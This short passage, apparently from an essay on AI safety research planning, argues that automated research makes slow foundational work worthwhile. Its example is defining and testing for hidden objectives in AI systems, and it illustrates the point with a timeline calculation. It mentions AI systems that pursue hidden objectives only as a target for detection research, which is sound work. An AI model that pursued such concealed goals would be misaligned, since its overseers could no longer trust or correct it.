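Automated research makes that slower work more promising than the dates alone would indicate, if the work produces something later systems can build on. If AI halved the remaining research time from year 3, the eight-year project would be ready in year 8.5 instead of year 11 and would miss a demand in year 8 by only half a year. A precise definition of a hidden objective, or a valid way to test for one, would give automated researchers a target they now lack.
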